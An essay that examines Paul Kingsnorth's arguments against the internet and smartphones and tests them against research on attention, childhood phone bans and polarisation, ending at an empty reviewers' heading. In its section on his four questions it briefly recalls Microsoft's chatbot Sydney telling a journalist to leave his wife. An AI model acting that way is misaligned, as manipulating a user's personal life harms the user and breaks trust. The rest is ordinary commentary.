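# Paul Kingsnorth on the internet, smartphones and life online

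## What Kingsnorth means by the Machine, and where the internet fits

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist and essayist who lives on a smallholding in the west of Ireland and writes about what modern technology does to people and places. He came to the subject through environmental activism. Cherwell's *In Conversation with Paul Kingsnorth* mentions his arrest at the Twyford Down road protest and his time as deputy editor of *The Ecologist*. *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (Gray, 2025) recounts that in 2009 he co-founded the Dark Mountain Project, a literary movement whose members had lost patience with an environmentalism of carbon targets. His novel *The Wake* won the Gordon Burn Prize in 2014. In January 2021, after periods of Buddhism and Wicca, he joined the Romanian Orthodox Church. Most of his non-fiction since then has been about Christianity or what he calls the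 Machine, and he tends to write about the two together.

Kingsnorth told Cherwell that the Machine is hard to define, which is why he ended up writing a 300-page book. He briefly describes it as a technological, cultural and political "matrix" that has been growing since at least the Industrial Revolution and that people can no longer live without. In *Can humanity survive the digital age?*, Johnson asked how he had come to name it, and Kingsnorth called it "both a way of seeing and the culture that grows from it". The way of seeing treats people and nature as replaceable parts in a mechanism. Christine Rosen's review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Witness to the Great Unsettling*, quotes a passage about the culture from his book, in which money, state power and manipulative technologies join in a war against roots and limits.

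Kingsnorth uses the word for both a mentality and the many wires, companies and ministries, though the mentality is much older. He told Sayers (2025), in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, that Pharaonic Egypt was already a machine with slaves for parts, an idea he borrowed from Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology. A concept that covers both the pyramids and the iPhone is open to the objection Charles Carman makes in The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*. Carman argues that some of the largest claims are too vague to call correct or incorrect, and that if a drive for control is the mark of the Machine, it is hard to say who stands outside it. His criticism seems right about the history, but Kingsnorth is much more specific about digital technology, which he regards as the Machine's most obvious form today.

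### The four Ps, the four Ss and the screen

His clearest statement of what people are losing comes in an extract from *Against the Machine*, published in UnHerd just before the book came out (Kingsnorth, 2025). He proposes that a living culture rests on four Ps: past (where it comes from), people (who it is), place (where it is) and prayer (where it is going). He concedes that this is a gross generalisation. He thinks a culture can manage without one of the four, as nomads manage without a fixed place, but is unlikely to survive losing two. England is his example of a country that has let go of nearly all of them.

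In Kingsnorth's account, the Machine replaces past, people, place and prayer with four Ss. Science explains where people come from, the self is who they are, sex is what they do, and the screen is where they are going. Science stands in for the past, the self for people and the screen for prayer. Sex takes the slot of place but answers a different question, so place has no real successor. That gap suits online life, which arguably happens nowhere in particular.

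In Kingsnorth's account, prayer points a culture towards God, but the screen now sets its direction instead. He describes the screen as both the main source of distraction from reality and the interface through which the Machine directs people into a "posthuman" future. Researchers can count the hours someone spends distracted by videos, but that count wouldn't settle whether screens are leading a whole society towards a life in which machines mediate everything.

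He was suspicious of phones well before he used these terms. In *Dark Ecology* (2012) he listed smartphones, e-readers and sat-navs among the things he avoided, but the essay mainly criticised brushcutters, genetically modified crops and a new breed of technology-loving green. Digital life became central three years later in *The keyboard and the spade* (2015), where he told New Statesman readers he had a hunch that the digital system was gaining a degree of autonomy. In 2021 he started a Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule, to develop the idea. In *A Map of the Abbey* (2026) he counts thirty essays on the Machine over two years. They include a 2023 series on the internet, which began that April with "The Universal" and continued with "The Neon God". By then his hunch had become a belief that the internet is a spiritual danger. He rewrote the thirty essays as *Against the Machine*,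 which appeared in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller.

### The progress trap

Kingsnorth's history and theology rest on a fairly simple claim about how technology works. A new device makes something easier, so people form habits around it. The habits turn into dependence because the older way falls out of use. Dependence then creates problems that only more technology can handle, and the cycle starts again. Kingsnorth takes the last step from Ronald Wright's *A Short History of Progress*, which calls it a "progress trap", a short-term improvement that turns out to be a step backward, usually once it is too late to change course.

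The examples in *Dark Ecology* are all about food. Some 15,000 years ago hunters became so good at killing that one site holds the remains of 1,000 mammoths and another those of more than 100,000 horses. The extra meat let them raise more children, who grew up to hunt a shrinking supply of game. People turned to farming because they had killed too many of the animals they lived on, and Kingsnorth cites Spencer Wells's *Pandora's Seed* for skeletal evidence that their health then got worse. The Green Revolution of the 1940s to 1970s fed perhaps a billion people with high-yield crops and pesticides, but it damaged soil and wildlife, and genetically modified crops followed as the remedy. By then nobody could go back to gentler methods because, as he told Cherwell, there were millions more mouths to feed.

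That lock-in is real, and it makes the farming case persuasive. Gray uses the same fact against him, arguing that most of the eight billion people now alive depend on mechanised agriculture, shipping and refrigeration, and would probably die without them.

The digital trap works differently. Kingsnorth says that banking, pensions, flights and concert tickets all moved online within twenty or thirty years, until living without a connection became almost impossible. He complained to Sayers about London cafés where customers have to scan a QR code to see the menu. But companies and governments removed the offline options and could restore them at some cost, without anyone starving, so this trap looks more like a policy than a law of history. Kingsnorth partly agrees about social media, since he told Cherwell's student readers that deleting their accounts is easy and that they don't need them.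 AI also fits the idea oddly, although the same interview presents it as a perfect case. A progress trap begins with something that solves a problem, and Kingsnorth complains that nobody can say what problem AI solves.

### The Myth of Neutral Technology

Kingsnorth rejects the idea that a phone is only a tool and that everything depends on how one uses it. In *The Neon God*, he calls this belief the Myth of Neutral Technology and treats it as a branch of the larger Myth of Progress. His reason follows from the first step of the trap. If a device invites certain habits, it has some of its effects before the owner decides whether to use it well or badly. He told Johnson that smartphones perform a task for people but also turn people into *their* task.

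He gets part of this from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, who held that every invention extends some human capacity, as a club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. McLuhan wrote in 1964 that electric media extend the central nervous system, and that the simulation of consciousness would come next. In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, Kingsnorth uses this idea to explain why the digital revolution feels unlike earlier ones. He could make more of one consequence, which is that a social media feed, unlike a wheel, affects the attention its user would need to judge it.

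Kingsnorth also draws on Kevin Kelly, the co-founder of *Wired* magazine, who welcomes the technology that Kingsnorth opposes. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly argues that all technology taken together now forms one self-developing force, which he names the technium, and that people should surrender to its advances. Kingsnorth realised a quarter of the way through that he was reading a religious text, but he also thought its description of technology was correct. Kelly is unusual among enthusiasts in refusing to call technology neutral, and Kingsnorth accepts his claim that the web of devices is becoming autonomous, though it still depends on people. Kelly grants that the technium "chips away at human dignity", but he promises liberation from the body and eventually from matter itself, which Kingsnorth says he doesn't want.

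Kingsnorth shifts between the modest claim that some designs push their users towards certain habits and the much stronger claim that technology as a whole has a direction nobody can alter. The first is hard to deny. Kingsnorth himself says he avoids gadgets "designed either to addict me or to harvest my information", and since companies put that push there, no technium is needed to explain it. The second claim is much harder to accept. Rosen, a mostly sympathetic reader, calls it techno-determinism and objects to his describing technology as "the driver of all change". The modest claim is enough to refute the Myth of Neutral Technology, but not to condemn technology in general, because it leaves open which devices push their users and how hard.

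### The spade and the keyboard

Kingsnorth's best attempt at sorting them began with an injury. In February 2015 his family planted about five hundred small trees on their land, after weeks of clearing thorns by hand. In June he still had tendonitis, which he blamed on the digging and more than twenty years of typing. He had wanted a low-impact forest, but he admits in the essay that he fell far short. The family made a two-hour journey in a diesel van to fetch the trees, a mechanical digger worked for a day, and the steel in their hand tools came from a distant mine and factory. Kelly would say the planting belonged to the technium, and Kingsnorth grants that in one sense he would be right.

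Kingsnorth still thinks the spade differs from the keyboard. If the industrial economy disappeared tomorrow, he could go on planting, because a spade is fairly simple to make, lasts a long time and needs no constant supply of energy. A keyboard is useless without the grid. He also says the two differ in purpose, though he explains little, and that "nobody ever got addicted to a spade". He accepts that some of these differences are a matter of degree, but insists that the degrees matter.

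But these criteria measure different things. Power and manufacture concern how tightly a tool binds its owner to an industrial system, while addiction concerns the tool's effect on its owner. A clay pipe needs no electricity and any village potter could make one, yet many people have become addicted to smoking them.

### Cochlear implants and Neuralink

Dee (2026) likes Kingsnorth but disagrees with him. In her Spectator article *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, she says that his way of thinking gives no way to distinguish a cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear, from the brain chip made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. She points out that eyeglasses, water filtration plants and MRI scanners are technology too, and so was the vaccine that ended smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century.

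This overstates Kingsnorth's views. He told Sayers that modernity creates lots of good and useful things, and that the Luddites, the English machine-breakers whose name he happily accepts for himself, rejected only certain types of technology. But Dee has a point, because Kingsnorth accepts some machines without having a reliable way to decide which ones. Eyeglasses do well on the spade test, since craftsmen were grinding lenses centuries before the factory system. The MRI scanner and the filtration plant do about as badly as the keyboard, because both need constant power and heavy industry. Cochlear implants and Neuralink chips fail equally, for the same reason. A test for addictiveness might favor the scanner, but it doesn't separate the implant from the chip, as there is little sign so far of anyone becoming addicted to either. Nor does it help to ask, as Kingsnorth does in The Free Press,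 whether a device serves humanity or the Machine, since that is the question the tests were supposed to answer.

Dee prefers to ask a question she finds in Ivan Illich, the social critic who wrote *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), about when a tool that used to serve its users begins to require them to serve it. She offers this as a better version of Kingsnorth's instinct, but he had been drawing on Illich for years. In 2012 Kingsnorth called the scythe a "tool for conviviality" and summarised Illich's worry that advanced tools move control from individuals to organisations, until people who once owned a tool become parts in a machine.

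Illich's question is a better test than the spade test, because a machine can use a lot of electricity and still pass. A patient has no further obligation to an MRI scanner once the scan is over. A cochlear implant makes its wearer dependent on a clinic and a manufacturer, which would have bothered Illich, but it gives hearing and otherwise interferes little with anyone's day. Neuralink's chip is harder to place. Its first users were paralysed people who control a computer with it, and for them it restores a capacity as plainly as the cochlear implant does. Musk has also talked of healthy people using such chips to merge with AI, and one can imagine a job market in which people who refused would lose their living. The same chip could then fall on either side of the threshold, depending on who had it and whether they were free to refuse.

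This is awkward for Kingsnorth, because if so much depends on who uses a thing and on what terms, the people who say "it depends what we do with it" were partly right. They were only partly right, since a feed designed to hold attention will tend to hold it whoever is scrolling. Still, Kingsnorth often writes as if he were classifying objects, when Illich's question is a way to classify the situations in which people use them.

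His account of the Luddites comes closer to what he needs. Kingsnorth (2023), following the sociologist Craig Calhoun, says they opposed machinery because it interfered with craft control, a decent livelihood and local autonomy, and thought technology should strengthen that "moral economy". That means judging a machine by what it does to a community, which can give surprising results. Some Deaf people have long opposed giving small children cochlear implants, Dee's example of a plainly benign technology, because they see a threat to sign language and the communities that have grown up around it.

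None of this does much to defend the smartphone. It needs charging every day, no village could make one, and it ties its owner to a handful of companies. It would also do badly on Dee's closing questions, such as whether a tool makes her more capable or more dependent. But the case against it rests mostly on addiction, because the MRI scanner also fails the tests of power and manufacture. Kingsnorth's evidence for addiction in 2015 was an invitation to walk down any city street and count the people looking at their phones. That would show how much people look at their phones, but not whether they could stop.

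## How he says screens change attention, community and childhood

Kingsnorth thinks people can't easily stop looking at their phones, partly because he expects he couldn't either. In February 2022 he told Tessa Carman, in an interview that Mere Orthodoxy published in 2023, that if he had a smartphone he would be checking his email and looking up websites when he should be looking at his children. He doesn't have one because he thinks he is as likely to get addicted as anyone else.

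Kingsnorth thinks the damage happens through habit. A phone is always within reach, so its owner gets into a habit of checking it that is hard to break, and gives less attention to the people in the same room. He objects to the Myth of Neutral Technology on the same grounds. Someone who used a phone to promote organic farming instead of watching pornography, he told Tessa Carman, would still be on it all day. In 2015 he had made a similar complaint about cafés where children stared at tablets instead of into the eyes of their "equally net-bound parents". He worries more about whom people are neglecting than about how well they concentrate, which makes his claim difficult to check because psychologists mostly measure concentration.

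### Attention

In his 2023 essay for The Free Press, Kingsnorth gave a second explanation, taken from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They compare people's meeting with AI to contact with alien life. "First contact" came with social media, when companies used algorithms to capture people's attention and direct it to their screens, and "second contact" began with the chatbots of 2023. Harris and Raskin say that if first contact was a battle, "humanity lost". Kingsnorth describes the losers as "smartphone junkies with anxious, addicted children".

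Harris and Raskin blame a particular kind of software. But email wasn't designed to keep Kingsnorth away from his children, so if he is right about himself, having the internet in his pocket is enough to do the harm. Better rules for social media feeds might fix the problem Harris and Raskin describe without helping someone who can't stop checking his email.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, ran a randomised trial that comes close to testing Kingsnorth's version. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, and asked them to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. About half were to start straight away, and the others served as the comparison group for two weeks before starting.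 In the first group, average phone screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

Attention improved slightly. In the five-minute test, people pressed the space bar when they saw a city and held back when they saw a mountain. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations of the individual changes, which the researchers compare to undoing ten years of ageing. In the group that started first, 59% of people did better on the second test, but so did 46% of those still waiting to start. The gains in well-being (0.45) and mental health (0.56) were larger but easier to doubt, because participants rated their own moods and knew that the study was about phones and well-being. Castelo and colleagues also point out that blocking Facebook alone makes people happier, but by only a fifth as much. This compares results from different studies, but it suggests that what Kingsnorth says about his inbox may describe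 the problem better than what Harris and Raskin say about algorithms.

The trial also offers some evidence on whether people could stop. Most participants said at the start that they wanted to use their phones less, and 79% felt highly capable of it. Only 266 of the 467 ever set up the block, and 119 kept it going for at least ten of the fourteen days. This seems to support Kingsnorth, but it doesn't prove addiction. The researchers paid people whether or not they kept to the block, and a phone without internet also loses its maps and banking app. Some participants may have given up because modern life is inconvenient without those things, which seems closer to his idea of a progress trap than to addiction.

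He told Tessa Carman that Christians could throw their smartphones in the river, then suggested burning them instead, for the river's sake. Less drastic measures may work as well or better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial in which some people gave up their phones for a week, some cut their use by an hour a day and the rest carried on as usual. Both changes increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among people who had only cut down. This counts against the idea that moderation is hopeless, though the result needs some caution because participants estimated their own phone use, which people do badly.

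Kingsnorth's evidence about reading is an anecdote he told in *Writers Against AI* in early 2026. A professor of English literature now assigns short extracts because his students can't concentrate on a whole novel. Similarly, Newport's *film students can no longer sit through films* quotes a journalist who heard from 20 film-studies professors that their students struggle with feature-length films. The professors blamed smartphones, but they also said the problem had grown since the pandemic, which disrupted schooling in many other ways.

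According to Trinity College Dublin, the literary scholar Ronan McDonald replied that people once feared novels as a distraction for workers and a danger to women. The novel is Kingsnorth's standard of a healthy attention span, so this history is a good reason to be wary of professors' complaints, but an earlier false alarm doesn't make the present one false. Castelo's test can't settle the matter either, since someone might get better at a five-minute task with pictures of cities and mountains and still never finish a long novel such as *Middlemarch*.

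### Community

Kingsnorth says phones take up the time that people used to spend together. Picking up on Tessa Carman's mention of a folk dance, he said that nobody has time for folk dancing if they are always on their phones. Castelo and colleagues found good support for this. During the block, participants said they spent more time socialising in person, exercising, enjoying nature, reading books and pursuing hobbies. The combined effect was 0.70, larger than the effects on mood or attention. Participants also felt more connected to other people (0.29), even though they called and texted about as much as before.

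But a dance needs many people to be free on the same evening, and the trial's participants gave up mobile internet individually. Tessa Carman noticed this problem in a book by Mark Boyle, a friend of Kingsnorth's who lives without electricity or a phone. Boyle describes pubs closing as young people leave, though emigration was emptying Irish villages long before smartphones. Carman remarked that life without technology can be lonely because the old community has gone. The trial may therefore understate what would happen if a whole village gave up its phones. It could also overstate the effect if part of the pleasure came from the novelty of two unusual weeks.

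Kingsnorth's second complaint is that phones bring the city into the countryside. As a boy he went walking in the English mountains with his father, and for days they could call his mother only if they found a phone box in a village. He told Tessa Carman that a person who moves to a farm now might as well be in the centre of London, because everyone on the farm has a phone. Christianity Today's *One Machine to Rule Them All* recounts his shock at seeing monks tapping on iPhones on Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in Greece. He wondered who could resist if the monks couldn't.

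A walker can still leave a phone at home, but Kingsnorth has lost a place where nobody else has one either. No trial of individuals could measure that loss. He also admits that when nobody carried a phone, someone could fall off a cliff and die without being able to call for help. Many people who live in remote places would gladly give up some wildness to avoid that, and he doesn't say why they would be wrong.

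### Tribal politics

Kingsnorth told Cherwell, "We wouldn't have a culture war if we didn't have social media." He said feeds show people ever more extreme material, from the right or the left, until they come away angry and hating the people they have "just been told to hate". Meanwhile, he said, the money goes to technology billionaires and nobody solves the problems under dispute.

The claim that social media caused the culture war is too strong. The American sociologist James Davison Hunter published a book called *Culture Wars* in 1991, and Pat Buchanan told the Republican convention in 1992 that the country was in a cultural war, more than a decade before Facebook existed. Kingsnorth allows that the issues would exist anyway, and in the same interview he gives a different cause: "We have a culture war because we don't have a culture." If the lack of a shared culture started the culture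 war, social media at most made it worse. He had made a similar claim to Tessa Carman in 2022, guaranteeing that there would be no culture war without smartphones, but then added a much more plausible version: "or at least it would be there at a much lower level".

Experiments give it some support. *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Target to Reduce Smartphone Use and Improve Mental Health* summarises a study by Allcott and colleagues, in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US election and became slightly happier and less depressed. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Other researchers have left people on social media and changed what they see. A team led by Andrew Guess put some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds in chronological order for three months around the 2020 election and detected no change in polarisation. In a ten-day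 experiment on X, published in 2025, a team led by Tiziano Piccardi moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feed, which shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

So feeds can make people somewhat more hostile, but in these experiments the effect was small or too small to detect. Kingsnorth could fairly reply that removing one person's feed for a month doesn't change the politicians, journalists and relatives around them, who have spent years performing for social media. But he would still have no evidence that the total effect is as large as he says.

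### Childhood

Kingsnorth told Tessa Carman that children and their parents are addicted to technology, and that anyone can see what pornography is doing to both. He added that this generation is so confused that children "don't know what their gender is" or what they should think about anything. He blames screens for all of this, but the evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

Kingsnorth is partly right about addiction. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) cites data from 29 countries in which between 3 and 14% of adolescents had problematic social media use. That is a great many unhappy teenagers, but a minority of their generation. He is also right that children see things online that they shouldn't. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites an Australian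 government study of children aged 10 to 15, in which about 70% of those on social media had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. Those figures cover harmful content in general, so they don't show how pornography affects children, and Kingsnorth offers no details of his own.

The claim about gender is much more disputed. Its supporters often cite a 2018 survey by Lisa Littman, who questioned parents instead of the young people and found many of those parents through websites sceptical of medical transition. A teenager who already has doubts about gender may go online to find others who share them, in which case the phone didn't cause the doubts. Kingsnorth treats his explanation as obvious and doesn't consider this possibility.

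Most research concerns mental health more broadly. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) that large reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Goodyear and colleagues found that each extra hour of phone use on a weekday went with a well-being score about half a point lower, on a scale from 14 to 70. They regarded three points as the smallest difference that matters, which would correspond to almost six extra hours a day. Weiss and Bonell add in *Smartphone use and mental health* (2025) that the evidence of causation is weak and that the influence probably runs both ways, since unhappy children may turn to their phones.

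Younger children may be more vulnerable. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study that followed the same adolescents from year to year, linked more than two hours of social media a day to a higher risk of depressive symptoms a year later. The estimated risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13. This method is better than a single survey, but it can't rule out that some other trouble at home or school led to both the heavy use and the symptoms.

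To learn whether school phone bans help, Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which banned recreational phone use during the day. Pupils at schools with bans spent about 40 minutes less on their phones in school hours, but the researchers found no evidence that these pupils used their phones less over the whole day or at weekends. Their well-being was no better either. After adjustment, their scores were half a point lower than those of pupils at schools that allowed phones, with a confidence interval from two points lower to one point higher, so a benefit of three points is unlikely.

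This is a poor result for school bans as most English schools run them, but it is little evidence for or against Kingsnorth's case. In 16 of the 20 stricter schools, pupils kept their phones switched off in their bags, and they seem to have made up the lost phone time later. Because pupils used their phones about as much as before, the study can't show what would happen if they used them far less.

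### Family pacts and Australia's ban

Tessa Carman told Kingsnorth about schools near her home where parents had agreed that their teenagers would have no smartphones, and he said "That's good." She also knew a group of local families who had ruled out both smartphones and social media for their children. They were about to hold the Scottish folk dance that he used as an example.

Pacts like these deal with a problem that neither a school ban nor his advice to individuals can solve. A child who is the only one without a phone misses the group chat and the plans made in it, and many parents give in for that reason. If ten families refuse together, their children can still make plans with each other. A pact also postpones the first phone, and Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the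 age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. But families who make pacts probably differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so seeing their children happy at a folk dance wouldn't prove that going without phones was the reason.

Australia is trying something similar by law. Since 10 December 2025 it has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with no penalties for children or parents. For the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed over 4,000 parents and children before the law took effect, and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Children can also watch a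 lot without an account, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives a smaller fall in overall use, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same period for *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026). More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or those of friends and family. Xinhua reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) that daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15.

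Most children in the eSafety Commissioner's survey reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, and 65.4% thought the law had made no difference to them. Most of the children hadn't left social media, so these results aren't evidence that it is harmless. They also still had their phones, and they used messaging apps and online games more often than before.

The more interesting changes were in social pressure. Before the law, 43.3% of children agreed that those without social media were missing out, and three months later 36.3% did. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These shifts are modest, but they are what a family pact tries to achieve, and they appeared across a country even though most children who had accounts kept them. The law may also have made some use less visible to parents. The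 share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and a pact would be very hard to maintain without that knowledge.

The evaluation will continue until late 2027, which is long for this kind of research. But Kingsnorth is talking about how a generation grows up, and the Australian children in these surveys had mostly formed their habits before the law took effect. A child who was eight when it began won't turn thirteen until about 2030, after the evaluation has ended.

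## Why he calls the internet a spiritual danger

Kingsnorth's deepest objection to the internet is religious. He set it out in 2023 in "Four Questions Concerning the Internet", a Substack essay in two parts, "The Universal" and "The Neon God". The condensed version in The Free Press opens with the sentence "The internet and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race." This echoes the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and who wrote the same thing about the Industrial Revolution. A reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, says it wouldn't have been shocking to find Kaczynski's line in Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine*, and adds that Kingsnorth explicitly rejects his violence. The book does include Kingsnorth's version of the line, which was the first sentence of "The Universal" and stayed when that essay became a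 chapter.

Kaczynski argued his point over 232 numbered paragraphs. Kingsnorth says he could fill a hundred pages trying to prove his own point, but that by now readers either agree or they don't. He instead asks what force lies behind the web and how people can break free of it, and he warns readers that things will "get supernatural".

### The four questions

Kingsnorth begins by asking why digital technology feels so revolutionary. He points to the arrival of AI, using examples from early 2023 that are now dated. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had told a journalist to leave his wife, and Kingsnorth reports as a marvel that chatbots had secretly taught themselves Persian. But in a comment under the original essay, apparently his own, he says he is writing about the entire internet and that AI is "just the latest manifestation of something much bigger".

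He then asks what impulse is making all this happen. He doesn't think growth and efficiency explain why people keep building things they fear. McLuhan's idea of an extended nervous system gives him part of an answer. But he says he understands the story better when he thinks like his ancestors, who believed in an unseen realm with demons in it, and he asks, "what if this is where these things are coming from?" McLuhan's idea doesn't take him that far, because an extension of human minds doesn't require any other kind of mind.

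His third question is whether talk of a new intelligence arriving is only a metaphor. Ezra Klein wrote in The New York Times that many AI developers feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth focuses on the verb, because to usher someone in is to guide them from somewhere else. He also quotes the transhumanist Martine Rothblatt, who says "we are making God", and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who answers "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

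Several readers had recommended Rudolf Steiner to Kingsnorth. Steiner was the occultist who founded a movement called anthroposophy. In a lecture in Zurich in 1919, he described three beings who work on humanity. Lucifer draws people away from matter towards pure spirit. Ahriman, whose name comes from a Zoroastrian demon, draws them into matter, and his realm is economics, science and machines. Christ resists both extremes and brings them together. Steiner thought that Ahriman's power had been growing since the fifteenth century and that he would take physical form around the present time.

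Kingsnorth writes, "I don't buy Steiner's theology", but he wonders how a figure like Steiner's Ahriman would go about appearing. He finds an answer in *The Computer and the Incarnation of Ahriman*, a 1986 paper by the computer scientist David Black. Black had noticed that long hours at a computer made his thinking more exact, but also more superficial and less patient with ambiguity. He proposed that Ahriman's body was made of electricity and that the computer was its working form. As computers were connected, they would form a single worldwide body for Ahriman to inhabit.

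Kingsnorth combines Black's idea of a body with McLuhan's nervous system and Kelly's technium, and concludes that people are building something that is starting to come alive. In his account, the internet is its nervous system, and cobalt, silicon and cities make up its body. Its mind comes from everything that users put online all day, "your mind and mine and your children's minds". He says nobody has to consent to this or even know about it. This is where he is closest to fact, because AI companies did train their models on enormous amounts of text that people had posted online, mostly without asking them. But that makes a chatbot a product of human writing, which is a reason to doubt that it has any other source.

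He is also impressed that such different people seem to tell the same story, but their accounts aren't independent. Black was applying Steiner's ideas. McLuhan, according to VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines*, owed a heavy debt to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought human minds were joining into one on their way to God. Since both men drew on mystics, it isn't very surprising that they sound mystical.

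The last of the four questions is how to live with all this, and Kingsnorth answers with technological askesis.

### A smartphone on Mount Athos

In "The Neon God", Kingsnorth describes the five days he spent as a pilgrim on Mount Athos in the summer of 2022. The monks there got their first landline only in 1995, and thirty years ago most people travelled on foot or by mule. Now there are buses, computer terminals and, to his distress, mobile phone masts. When he first saw a monk pull a smartphone from his long black robes, he "nearly fell over backwards". He grants that the phone could have a practical explanation, but he took it as confirmation of his old instinct that digital and sacred things are "fatal to each other".

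He also learned how few religious people share that instinct, and he gives much worse examples. A robot called Mindar recites Buddhist sutras at a temple in Kyoto, where one of the monks is excited that it can never die. BlessU-2, a robot from a Protestant church in Germany, can "forgive your sins in five different languages". Kingsnorth plays these for laughs, but they support his argument better than the monk with a phone does, because a robot that forgives sins has taken over part of a priest's role, while the monk may only be using his phone for everyday errands.

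Kingsnorth went back to Mount Athos in January 2025. He said it had electricity, internet, roads and cars, which he thought the monks should have resisted. Yet he came home with a stillness that he attributed to prayer. If digital technology were fatal to the sacred, he should have found much less of the sacred there.

### Storm Éowyn

Later that month a storm left 700,000 people in Ireland without electricity. In an essay for UnHerd, Kingsnorth (2025) describes his household's 48 hours without power. He sat by the fire with a whiskey and did nothing. The family read books instead of websites, and the teenagers had to come out of their bedrooms. For the first day he dreamed of living like this forever, but by the second the house was very cold and he missed the electric shower.

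He is open about the shower, which makes the essay better. His explanation of the stillness is harder to follow. He borrows from the philosopher Jeremy Naydler the idea that electricity is a spiritual force, and suggests that prayer and electricity may be "fighting a war". That argument would apply to a kettle as much as to a phone. But while the power was off, he and his wife reminisced about how much better life was in the 1980s and 1990s, when there were already electric showers but not yet the web. Those memories are a reason to blame the internet, which is more believable than blaming electricity.

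The storm was a poor test of life without the internet, because it also took away Kingsnorth's lights, heating and work, and he had just come back from a monastery.

### Silence and demons

Kingsnorth says that screens crowd out prayer and silence, and that some hostile being may be acting through them. He doesn't separate these claims, though they need different kinds of evidence and an atheist could accept the first.

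Researchers could test whether screens crowd out prayer by blocking the internet on religious people's phones for a few weeks, much as Castelo's team did with their volunteers, and recording how long people prayed or sat quietly. The results would count against Kingsnorth if people watched television instead, or if those who pray with an app such as Hallow prayed less without it. He is probably right that phones reduce silence, because they fill the idle minutes in queues and on buses that used to provide much of it. Their effect on prayer is less certain, since some people need an app to remind them to pray.

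The claim about a hostile being is hard to disprove. A chatbot that threatened people would fit it, but so would a kind and helpful one, because the devil of Christian tradition is a deceiver. Kingsnorth mostly bases the claim on his faith. He told Plough (2023) that a Christian has to believe in beings that oppose God, and that they will "pretty obviously" work through technology because it is the best way to get people's attention. Someone could have said the same of the printing press or the radio. In the same interview he repeated another person's description of the internet as a "giant global Ouija board". He also pointed out that the first Apple computer went on sale for $666.66, though he allowed that the price might be a coincidence or a joke. Steve Wozniak, who designed the computer, has said he just liked repeating digits.

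The engineers' religious language is evidence only about the engineers. People who prayed to Zeus for rain were sincere, but their sincerity is not evidence of what causes rain. Kingsnorth also handles the language loosely. He introduces "usher" as something "they told him straight", though it was Klein's word, from Klein's summary of what developers had said. He lists Rothblatt's talk of making God alongside a remark by Kevin Kelly, who finds more of God in a phone than in a tree frog. But Kelly is a Christian, and he was talking about a God who already exists. The quotations do support a smaller charge, that some influential people have religious hopes for their machines. Christians call that idolatry, and it doesn't require a demon. It should worry other people too, since someone who expects to build a god may accept risks that nobody would take to build a better search engine.

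One of Kingsnorth's Substack readers asked him how he could tell demonic causes from psychological ones, and why he found the answer obvious. In the 2023 essay he had written that "it seems obvious to me" that something was on its way in. In the book, as quoted by Tyson in *Book Review*, he changed the phrase to "it feels to me as if". The new wording is more honest, but his own church has reasons to be wary of it. In the same passage, he accuses those who hope to build God of *prelest*, the Orthodox term for spiritual delusion. Orthodox teachers have usually aimed that warning at believers who trust their own spiritual impressions. They advise looking at what a practice does to a person over time, which for the internet means looking at how much people pray and how they treat each other.

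In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat for The New York Times, *‘This Is the War Against Human Nature’*, Kingsnorth said there is "something very spiritually dark about the internet" and asked whether people are creating these things or summoning them. The publicity for his interview on The Russell Moore Show, *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025), mentions the Ouija board again. It says he sees AI "not as invention, but as invocation", which is the show's wording, not his. Douthat, who is Catholic, doesn't go as far. He told the New Statesman (2025) that AI engineers are doing "a bit of magic", but he thinks any sign of consciousness in an AI is probably an imitation.

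### What reviewers made of it

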